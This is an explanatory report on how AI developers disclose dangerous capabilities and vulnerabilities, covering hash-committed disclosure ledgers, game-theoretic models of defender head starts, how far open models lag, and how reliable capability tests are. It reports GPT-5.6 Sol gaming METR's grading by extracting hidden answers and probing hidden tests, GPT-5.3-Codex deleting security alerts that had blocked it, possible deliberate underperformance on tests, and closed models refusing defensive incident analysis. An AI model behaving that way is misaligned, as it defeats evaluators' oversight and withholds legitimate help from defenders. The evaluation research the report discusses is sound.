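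A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different code. The procedure has four steps:

1. Anthropic writes a report of a flaw, or a program that exploits it, and publishes only the hash of that file.
2. It tells the software's maintainers privately.
3. After a fix or a deadline, it publishes the file.
4. Anyone can compute the hash of the published file and compare it with the earlier code.

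This relies on two properties of SHA-3, the family of hash functions Anthropic uses. Working backwards from the code to the file is impractical, so attackers learn nothing from the code. Finding two different files with the same code is also impractical, so Anthropic can't write a better report in July and pretend it had that report in April. For the 224-bit codes in the April post, finding such a pair by brute force would take around 2<sup>112</sup> attempts, or about 5 followed by 33 zeros.

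Secrecy also requires that nobody can guess the file's contents. If Anthropic hashed only a program's name, an attacker could hash the names of all well-known programs and look for a match. A detailed report or a piece of exploit code has far too many possible wordings for an attacker to try them all.

The hash becomes evidence of a real flaw only when Anthropic releases the file and a maintainer or another expert confirms what it describes. Before the release, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the file could be empty. They therefore promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever was responsible for the software.

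### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic now does this on a much larger scale. Its disclosure dashboard listed 7,349 hashes on 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each entry starts as a hash and a date. Once a report has gone to the maintainers, Anthropic adds its status and the severity ratings. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes.

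Someone could cheat a system like this by committing to thousands of guesses and revealing only the correct ones. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash and by marking the findings it withdraws, so readers can count the failures. But if a finding was withdrawn before it was revealed, readers see only a hash and a date and can't learn what went wrong. The hashed document also includes Claude's original severity rating, so Anthropic can't quietly lower an exaggerated rating after a maintainer disagrees.

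The dates are weaker evidence. They come from Anthropic's records, and the company says they can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. A hash can prove that Anthropic had a file only from the time an outsider saw the hash, so the proof is stronger if someone else keeps dated copies of the ledger.

The system also depends on Anthropic releasing the files on time. About three weeks after the ledger opened, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten findings that were still secret after the 90-day deadline, with 168 more due in the following month. Garrity also objected that Anthropic published severity ratings without the measurements behind them. The ledger was missing the only numbered flaw in Anthropic's original announcement, which was in the FreeBSD operating system. The dashboard now includes that flaw, along with many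 others whose disclosure deadlines have passed.

### When a patch reveals the attack

Publishing a fix also gives away information, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the relevant code change, and the model wrote working exploits without help. Each exploit would previously have taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. Disclosing that a software flaw existed therefore increasingly gives attackers nearly everything they need to exploit it.

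Those who disclose a flaw usually wait after the patch is released before explaining the flaw, so that users have time to install the patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets this wait at 30 days for full technical details. The wait denies attackers an easy explanation, but it no longer delays anyone who can read the patch and has a model as good as Mythos Preview.

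Anthropic is also shortening its 90-day deadline for publishing flaws. For those it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and others after 45. The deadline drops to seven days if someone is already using the flaw in attacks. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days.

A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers and gets warnings to users sooner. But maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November. Unless they patch much faster, Anthropic will have to publish many unpatched flaws or make frequent exceptions. Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them large numbers of reports, which would help more than the deadline itself.

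Secrecy can also keep information from people who need it for defence. Members of Project Glasswing worked under confidentiality terms, which Anthropic says the partners had requested. Anthropic later relaxed the terms so that members could share important findings more widely, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. Financial regulators had been privately pressing for this, because the programme left out most of the bodies that supervise banks (The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*).

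### Telling governments and other developers

Some findings are too sensitive to publish but too important for one company to keep to itself. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed handling them by adapting vulnerability disclosure to the abilities of AI models. A developer, outside tester or independent researcher who discovered a worrying ability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would assess the report and pass it to the agencies and other organisations best placed to prepare a defence.

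The comparison with software is imperfect. Mozilla is clearly responsible for a flaw in Firefox and can fix it, but no one has that role when a model can help with dangerous laboratory work. The response might involve DNA suppliers, hospitals and vaccine makers, and could take years. A coordinator would therefore spend much of its time working out who needs to know and how much to tell them.

The United States had part of such a system when O'Brien and colleagues wrote. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government's voluntary tests and California's rules on reporting risks and incidents now do part of what the order did. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also send reports on their models to the European Commission's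 AI Office. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

These arrangements mostly serve developers. None of them clearly gives independent researchers a single office that must accept reports of any dangerous ability and pass them to defenders. Incident rules also tend to apply too late, since a model can have a dangerous ability for months before anything goes wrong.

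Telling other developers about a capability finding can reduce the risk or increase it. A company that learns what a rival's model can do may test its own for the same ability and add safeguards. It may also decide that a goal it had thought unrealistic is worth pursuing. A warning that names the risk and a suitable safeguard, but not the training method, would help other companies test and protect their models while revealing less.

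### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of its models' progress that it had previously kept private. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports how well successive base models predict text. A base model is a model that has finished pretraining, the long first stage of training, but has not yet been taught to follow instructions or reason at length. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times.

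Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens. If the test has *N* tokens, and the model gave probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>)

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. Perplexity is *e* raised to this score. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, which are standard for this measure.

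| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An internal model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Major results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Something new, but OpenAI doesn't know what |

These numbers are no use to someone planning an attack. Reporting them puts OpenAI at a disadvantage because, as Pachocki acknowledged, competitors now have a clearer picture of where the company stands. He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

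Microsoft soon published its own score of 0.819 for the MAI-2 base model, about the same as the score for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This comparison is unusually direct because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data and both companies divide text into tokens the same way. Other developers generally don't have access to that data and divide text differently.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring bits per byte instead, which divides the prediction error by the number of bytes of text rather than the number of tokens. If two models both have a log-perplexity of 0.8, but one's tokens average four bytes and the other's average three, the first scores about 0.29 bits per byte and the second about 0.38, so the first is better at predicting the same text. The developers would still need to agree on a test set that none of them had trained on.

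### What the figures leave out

The main criticism is that perplexity does not capture anything a model learns after pretraining. thezvi observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although nearly three years separate them. A regulator watching only perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period, which came from later training and from models that reason before they answer.

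The shape of the graph is also open to question. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the curve partly reflects how OpenAI took the measurements. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI itself says the amount of test data is small. Outsiders can't settle this because the test consists of private code.

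Some code is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so no model can reduce its prediction error to zero, and nobody knows how low the error can go. Mint's *Explained* reports that OpenAI expects apparent progress to slow as models approach this floor, while each small improvement represents a larger gain in ability. A cap based on perplexity would therefore become harder to set as it became more important.

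Google DeepMind researchers correctly objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*), but OpenAI proposed the score as a sign of general progress, not accuracy. A more serious problem is that the score can't predict particular dangers. Pachocki himself wrote that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Governments can use the scores as a warning that something new may be coming, but not to decide whether hospitals or banks should prepare for it.

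Supporters still wanted other companies to publish their perplexity figures. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit, and thezvi argued that even figures that couldn't be compared across companies would show how fast each company was improving. Anthropic may have had a legal reason not to publish. It had just sold shares to the public, and thezvi thought it would probably have to wait until its quiet period ended on 14 December. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI's post nor TechCrunch's coverage mentions any other developer agreeing to the proposed limits.

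### The loss to replication and the gain in safety

Withholding details lets mistakes survive longer, and Anthropic's severity ratings are an example. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that outside contractors had reviewed 198 of Claude's findings and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. But as Garrity noted, Anthropic acknowledged in a later update on the ledger that Claude had rated flaws as more severe than outside reviewers did. Garrity's later article, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' own and also found that Claude's tended to be higher. The samples differ, and maintainers may play down flaws in their own code. But nobody outside Anthropic could have made that comparison from the totals alone.

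Anthropic also corrected itself in November, reducing three of its published totals after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates. That is to its credit, but readers had relied on the higher numbers until then.

The gain in safety is harder to observe, because it consists of attacks that didn't happen. Its size depends mostly on how long an attacker would need to work out the missing details. An attacker could need years to reconstruct the questions and answers in a virology test, and few honest readers need to see them. Working out a software flaw could take days once the patch is public, so there is little reason to keep the details secret for long after users have had time to install the patch.

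When the details must stay private, a qualified outsider can repeat the test and publish whether the result held up. This preserves much of the value of replication if the outsider can choose which cases to check and doesn't need the developer's permission to report a disagreement. The contractors who reviewed those 198 findings were working for Anthropic, which reported their verdict in its own post.

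## Whether restricting access helps defenders more than attackers

An outsider can confirm that a developer's finding is real, but that doesn't show that restricting the model made anyone safer. Safety depends on what defenders and attackers each do with the time the restriction gives them. Skilled attackers may use it to find another model or method that gives them about the same capability, while many defenders remain without it.

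Two mathematical models from 2026 express this problem in measurable quantities. One supports giving defenders a head start. The other shows how much that conclusion depends on attackers being unable to get the capability elsewhere.

### A contest in which the developer moves first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the others respond to it. The developer first chooses when attackers will get its new model. A defender and an attacker then compete over the same software flaws for 48 one-week rounds.

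The developer can give both sides the new model at once, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or keep it from both. A side without the new model uses the previous generation.

The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can also find the flaw by working backwards from a released patch. In each round, each side attempts one step on one flaw, and its chance of success depends on which model it has. Each week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw adds one unit to the defender's losses, and this amount falls as users install the patch.

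Solving the game backwards from the last week gives the best play for both sides under every release date. The developer then picks the date that minimises the defender's losses plus a penalty for each week of delay.

Equal access favours the attacker because the attacker has fewer steps. If a step has a probability *p* of succeeding each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. The paper gives an attacker using Claude Mythos Preview a 31% chance each week of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of writing an exploit, so the two steps take 3.2 and 3.8 weeks, or about 7.1 in total. The defender also needs 3.2 weeks to find the flaw, then 3.2 to write a patch, 2.7 to test it and one to ship it, or about 10.2 in total. The same calculation gives the averages below for the other models in the paper. They are for a single flaw and exclude exploits that the attacker develops from the patch.

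| Model that both sides use | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Attackers and defenders both get faster with each model, but attackers gain more. With GPT-4o the defender would usually ship a patch first, but with Mythos Preview the attacker is ready three weeks earlier. A better model also doesn't make users install patches any faster.

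Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides improve and neither gets ahead. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, their measure of attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's total loss hardly changed, going from 13.79 to 13.22. They claim that equal improvement can leave defenders worse off, but over the whole series defenders ended up slightly better off. The results better support a weaker claim, that defenders gain almost nothing from a better model if attackers get it on the same day.

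Defenders gain much more from a head start. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the patch takes 10.2 weeks and the exploit takes 11.7, so the defender now finishes first on average. In the full game, the defender's loss falls from 13.22 to 9.47.

In a game involving two flaws, the best choice was to give defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks before everyone else. The defender lost 3.48 fewer units than if everyone had received it at once, while the developer lost 1.2 units because of the delay. Anthropic actually waited nine weeks before a public release and restricted the model's hacking abilities for longer.

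### What the 80 to 95% figure measures

The researchers were unsure of the success rates, so they drew 150 random sets of rates for each step from one AI model to the next. Giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, and the share was highest for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. These runs used one flaw, and the median head start for that step was 12 weeks, half as long as in the game with two flaws. The game is therefore a much better guide to whether defenders should go first than to how long their head start should be.

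The main weakness is that the success rates are a language model's estimates rather than measurements. The researchers had GPT-5.1 play a panel of five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. It read benchmark results and system cards and, in each role, estimated the weekly chance of success at each step. The random draws reflect how far the five answers differed, but five roles played by one model are likely to share its mistakes. If GPT-5.1 is too optimistic about how fast companies test patches, all five estimates will be too high, and the draws won't reveal the error.

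One of the panel's estimates already looks doubtful. The panel gave an attacker with Mythos Preview a 29% chance each week of turning a shipped patch into an exploit, which implies an average of more than three weeks. Yet Landolt and colleagues write in their introduction that this work now takes hours. They found that this rate had the least influence on their results, so correcting it might not change much. The defender's losses depended most on the rates for writing and testing patches, which are equally speculative.

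The rules of the game also favour giving the defender a head start. Withholding the model from everyone could hardly be the best option, because a head start lasting all 48 weeks costs the developer the same and leaves the defender better equipped. There is only one defender, so no defender is denied early access. The attacker has only the older model until the developer releases the new one, and cannot steal the new model or download a similar one.

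### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) allows for both attackers and defenders looking for substitutes when a model is withheld. It divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Defenders are scattered across many organisations, often with little money. Opportunists will misuse a model if it is easy to get but won't go to much trouble for one.

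A group's substitution rate is how quickly it finds an adequate substitute while the developer restricts the original. Commey assumes that a group still looking has the same chance of success every day. At a rate of 0.95 a year, the average wait is 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is exp(−0.95*t*). The rates of independent routes add, so theft at 0.50 a year and foreign releases at 0.45 would together give 0.95.

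His baseline uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so defenders wait about 1.43 years on average.

If attackers find substitutes faster, restriction gives them an advantage over defenders. Call the attackers' rate *s* and the defenders' rate *d*.

1. After *t* years of restriction, attackers have a substitute with probability 1 − exp(−*st*), and defenders with probability 1 − exp(−*dt*).
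2. If *s* is larger than *d*, then exp(−*st*) is smaller than exp(−*dt*) at every moment after the start. Attackers are therefore always more likely than defenders to have the capability.
3. To compare the whole future, weight each moment by exp(−*rt*), where *r* is a discount rate that makes later years count for less, and add up the results. The attackers' total is 1/*r* − 1/(*r* + *s*), which equals *s*/(*r*(*r* + *s*)). The defenders' total has the same form, with *d* in place of *s*.
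4. This total grows as the rate grows, so the attackers' total is larger exactly when *s* is larger than *d*.

With his discount rate of 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. If the developer released the model immediately and everyone could use it right away, both groups would get the full 2.86 and the attackers' advantage would disappear. These are averages, and in any particular case a defender might find a substitute first.

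### Why this doesn't settle the case for release

Releasing the model removes the attackers' advantage by giving everyone more capability, including attackers. The groups that would otherwise have lacked access gain the most. The table shows the situation after one year at the baseline rates, assuming the model is equally useful to each group.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Capability that release adds |
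|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.61 | exp(−0.95) = 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.50 | exp(−0.70) = 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Close to 0 | Close to 1 |

Defenders gain more from release than sophisticated attackers do, as critics of restriction would expect, but opportunists gain the most. The net effect depends on what each group would do with the capability. Suppose full access would let defenders prevent 10 units of harm, sophisticated attackers cause 8 and opportunists cause 3. Release would then prevent 5.0 more units of harm and cause 6.1 more. If opportunists would cause only 1 unit with full access, the added harm would fall to 4.1, and release would prevent more harm than it caused. These figures are invented, and they leave out any lasting loss from releasing model weights, which nobody can recall.

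Whether release helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers also depends on the assumptions. The two groups would gain equally if the model were about 1.3 times as useful to the attackers as to the defenders. If defenders found substitutes faster than attackers, release would help the attackers more. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and attackers at a rate of 0.2, and the attackers gain 3.7 times as much from release as the defenders.

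Commey then compares four policies on a single scale that includes the ordinary benefits of access, misuse and irreversible losses. At his baseline, a head start for defenders followed by open release scored best (−1.07), then immediate open release with safeguards (−1.11), permanently controlled access (−1.46) and open release with minimal restrictions (−1.96). The head start scored better than immediate release even though attackers find substitutes faster than defenders in this baseline. Safeguards improve the score of open release, despite skilled users being able to remove them, because he assumes they still deter many opportunists.

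No single policy was best across all 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so they aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access rose to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4%.

The amount of opportunistic misuse affected the case for controlled access more than the attackers' speed did. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. It was best in 25.3% of the combinations with the slowest attackers and 12.9% of those with the fastest. So showing that a state agency can easily get a substitute answers only part of the argument for restriction.

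### Whether defenders can finish in time

A head start protects people only if defenders deploy their fixes before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this. It uses one more rate, *m*, for how quickly the selected defenders deploy protection once they have the model. Commey assumes that deployment is equally likely to finish on any day. The window lasts *t* years.

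The chance that defenders finish in a very short interval at time *x* is *m* × exp(−*mx*) times the length of the interval. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that moment is exp(−*sx*). Both have to happen, so multiply them to get *m* × exp(−(*m* + *s*)*x*). Adding this up over every moment from the start of the window to its end gives

chance of success = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

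This matches Commey's Proposition 5 and reproduces his example of a window that seems long but does little to help defenders. With *m* = 0.5, *s* = 4 and a one-year window, defenders succeed only about 11% of the time.

The table applies the formula to shorter windows. The value *m* = 4 is illustrative and means defenders take three months on average. Commey's baseline is 2.5, which means nearly five months. An attacker rate of 2.2 means an average wait of about five and a half months.

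| Defenders' rate and window | *s* = 0.95 | *s* = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 2.5, three months | 42% | 37% |
| *m* = 4, three months | 57% | 51% |
| *m* = 4, six months | 74% | 62% |
| *m* = 8, three months | 80% | 72% |

In a three-month window, slow defenders are a bigger problem than fast attackers. Even if attackers never found a substitute, defenders with *m* = 4 would finish within the window only 63% of the time. Doubling their speed raises the chance of success more than doubling the window does, and it doesn't make the public wait longer. This favours paying for engineers and testing over extending the window.

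### How far open models lag behind

The best public evidence on how soon a substitute appears comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones. The research group Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index and found that, from January to May 2026, open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag was six months.

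The lag may be longer than that. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on public ones, and that its index can't include unreleased closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warned that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance.

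AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from simulated multi-step attacks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The Decoder reports a similar estimate of 5.7 months by Lyptus Research. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber benchmarks.

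These figures suggest that Commey's baseline is too slow. He assumes that sophisticated attackers wait more than a year on average, but they could download an open model as good as today's best closed one in about half that time. A rate of 2.2 fits the middle of AISI's range. AISI cautions, however, that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump made by Mythos Preview.

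The lag doesn't support Commey's argument about unequal access, though, because defenders can download an open model on the same day as attackers. If open releases were the only route to access, *s* and *d* would be equal, and withholding a model would delay both sides by the same amount. Any inequality has to come from other routes, such as theft, or from the cost and skill needed to run the model. Commey acknowledges that his model leaves out events that reach every group at once.

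Adding such events greatly changes the one-year example. If open releases add 2.2 to every group's rate, then after a year releasing the original model adds only 0.04 of the capability to sophisticated attackers, 0.06 to defenders and 0.11 to opportunists, because most people could have a substitute by then. The dispute over whom restriction delays would mostly concern the first few months.

Treating a lag as a constant daily chance can also overstate the risk from open models. At *s* = 2.2, it gives attackers a 42% chance of finding a substitute within three months, but if open models always trail by at least four months, none will arrive in that time. The 51% in the table is therefore too pessimistic if open releases are the main danger, and the true figure could be closer to 63%. This doesn't apply to theft, which could happen on the first day.

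An open model may be an adequate substitute for some tasks but not others. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself if someone gave it a way in, although it never managed to run code of its choice in their exploit-writing test. Open models may therefore already be good enough for someone extorting small firms, but they may not be for someone trying to break into a well-protected browser.

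Defenders sometimes also need substitutes because a better model they pay to use refuses to help with defence. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026, its team first tried leading closed models through their APIs. According to Commey, the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face is a capable technology company, so the case doesn't show that a hospital could do the same.

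### How long patches and exploits take

A deployment rate of 4 is probably optimistic, because real patches reach users more slowly than that rate implies. Landolt and colleagues cite figures from the security company Edgescan, which put the average time to fix a flaw in the software sector at about 63 days. They treat this as the time until every user has the patch. But if 63 days is the average and users install the patch at a steady pace, the last of them would have it after about 126 days.

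Adding those 63 days to the 10.2 weeks the defender needs to ship a patch gives about 19 weeks, or a rate of roughly 2.7 a year. This is close to Commey's 2.5, although the 2.7 is partly based on the panel's guesses.

Project Glasswing's record for open-source software is worse. By 2 November, Anthropic knew of enough patches to cover only 39% of the flaws it had reported by 22 May, more than five months earlier. Some of those patches may have been for flaws reported later, so the implied rate is about 1.1 at most. Anthropic may have missed some patches, but this rate doesn't include the time users take to install them. At *m* = 1.1 and *s* = 2.2, a three-month window succeeds only about 19% of the time.

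Writing an exploit can take much less time. Landolt and colleagues, citing industry sources, say attackers can turn a patch into an exploit within hours. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from Firefox fixes that were already public in the code but had not yet reached users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 per release, and each attack needed only one click from the victim.

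In the game, the attacker can't study a patch until the defender ships it. Epoch AI's result shows that attackers can start earlier when a project develops its code in public. They also don't need the newest closed model, because GLM-5.3 is open. Giving defenders early access to a better model may therefore increase the number of fixes that attackers can study before users install them. Installing fixes sooner after they are published would help, whatever the developer decides about release.

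The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes two people who disagree about whether attackers or defenders adapt faster. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Delangue's argument is strongest for cloud services, where one company can update everyone at once. For hospitals, which have to test and install updates themselves, the patching times support Papadatos's argument.

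### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most useful missing number is how long defenders take to put protection in place after getting a model. Developers that offer early access could ask each member to record when it first used the model, when it fixed each flaw and when half its users had installed the fix. Organisations without early access could record the same dates for comparison. However long a head start lasts, its chance of success can't exceed *m*/(*m* + *s*), where *m* is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and *s* is the rate at which attackers find substitutes for the model. It will therefore fail more often than it succeeds if *m* is less than *s*.

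The attackers' rate is harder to measure, since a state agency won't announce that it has stolen a model. After an attack, investigators could publish which model the attackers used and how they got it, if they can find out. This would give only the latest possible date on which the attackers got the substitute, but that would be better than inferring the date from benchmarks. Commey also proposes recording four dates for every model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when its weights were published and when each group could actually use it.

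Timing real repairs would test Landolt and colleagues' result more directly than another panel could. Researchers could give some maintainers a new model and others an older one, assign comparable flaws at random, and record how long each group took to write and test a patch. They could time exploit-writing the same way on isolated copies of the software. If the newer model speeds up patching as much as attacking, the attacker's three-week lead with Mythos Preview might shrink or disappear.

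Researchers know least about opportunists, although Commey's results depend heavily on them. They could learn more by running decoy computers and comparing attacks in the months before and after a capable open model appears. A rise in competent attacks by people who had previously shown little skill would strengthen the case for restriction. If attacks hardly changed after several such releases, the main harm from open weights in his model would look much smaller. A single release wouldn't be enough to tell, because closed models and ordinary hacking tools improve over the same months.

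## Whether test results are firm enough to carry the decision

Predictions about how attackers and defenders would use a model assume that it has the relevant ability. Developers infer whether it does from tests, and the same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on how they run the tests.

### What a score depends on

In one of Anthropic's tests of research skill, a model has to make a small, computation-heavy program run faster. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equal to eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours. With the standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up, which is below the eight-hour mark. The same model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, which is above the 40-hour mark.

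Elicitation can also fail by accident. Anthropic found that a bug had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once. It reran the tests on Opus 4.6, and the new scores didn't change its earlier conclusions, but it could not have known that before rerunning them.

A high score can also mislead if the test is easier than the real task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that this coding model passed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks. A pass required only one success in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeded 5% of the time would have about a 56% chance of passing a given scenario (1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup>). The simulated networks also had weaker defences than a hardened target and less clutter than a network people have worked in for years. In a separate test by the security company Irregular, a near-final version of the model solved none of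 the multi-stage attacks it was given.

Margins of error leave out most of this uncertainty. OpenAI explains that its confidence intervals mainly reflect how much a model's results vary when it retries the same problems. They don't fully reflect how the score would change with different problems, so they can be too narrow on a small test.

The model that testers examine may also differ from the product. For its longest biology studies of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse requests, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the product.

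Testing the finished product can instead understate what a model can do. GPT-5.2 Thinking declined or only partly answered 30% of one set of biology questions, which explained an apparent dip in its score. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts such responses as successes. This keeps refusals from hiding an ability, though it may credit the model with answers it couldn't have given.

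Models may also underperform on purpose, or behave differently when they recognise a test.

### When the tests become too easy

Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to show that its models could not greatly speed up AI research. A model that failed them probably lacked skills it would need to do so. Mythos Preview beat the best human results on all of them, so Anthropic could no longer use the tasks to show that it was below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that its assessments "increasingly rely on subjective judgments".

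Some of those judgements came from a survey of 18 staff members. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time.

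Anthropic also had to explain why its models were improving faster than before. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. Only a speed-up caused by automation would count towards the threshold. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to support publicly, because the details were sensitive.

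Staff who work with a model every day notice weaknesses that benchmarks miss, and Anthropic's conclusion may well be right. But their first impressions can be wrong. In the early weeks, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions, and each turned out to be smaller than they had thought or of a different kind.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even a test with plenty of difficult tasks may not give a usable number. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.

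METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
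|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

None of these methods is clearly right. Scoring cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, though it might have. Scoring it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon, which is why the interval is so wide. METR also believes the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so all three estimates partly depend on that wording.

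The best way to score cheating depends on what the test is for. A company that wants to automate research gets little from a model that fakes its results, so it makes sense to score cheating as failure. In a hacking test, finding an unintended way in may be the skill the testers want to measure. During one of OpenAI's simulated attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts that had blocked it, and then completed the task. OpenAI described this as realistic but unintended and fixed the flaw, after which the model failed the scenario.

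METR did not consider any of its three numbers robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review the post containing this conclusion before publication. METR based the conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That was reasonable, because a sudden jump to hundreds of hours would have been surprising, but an argument from the trend is least reliable when a model has jumped ahead of it.

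### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Tests of the model alone also leave out the person using it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help beginners in a real laboratory.

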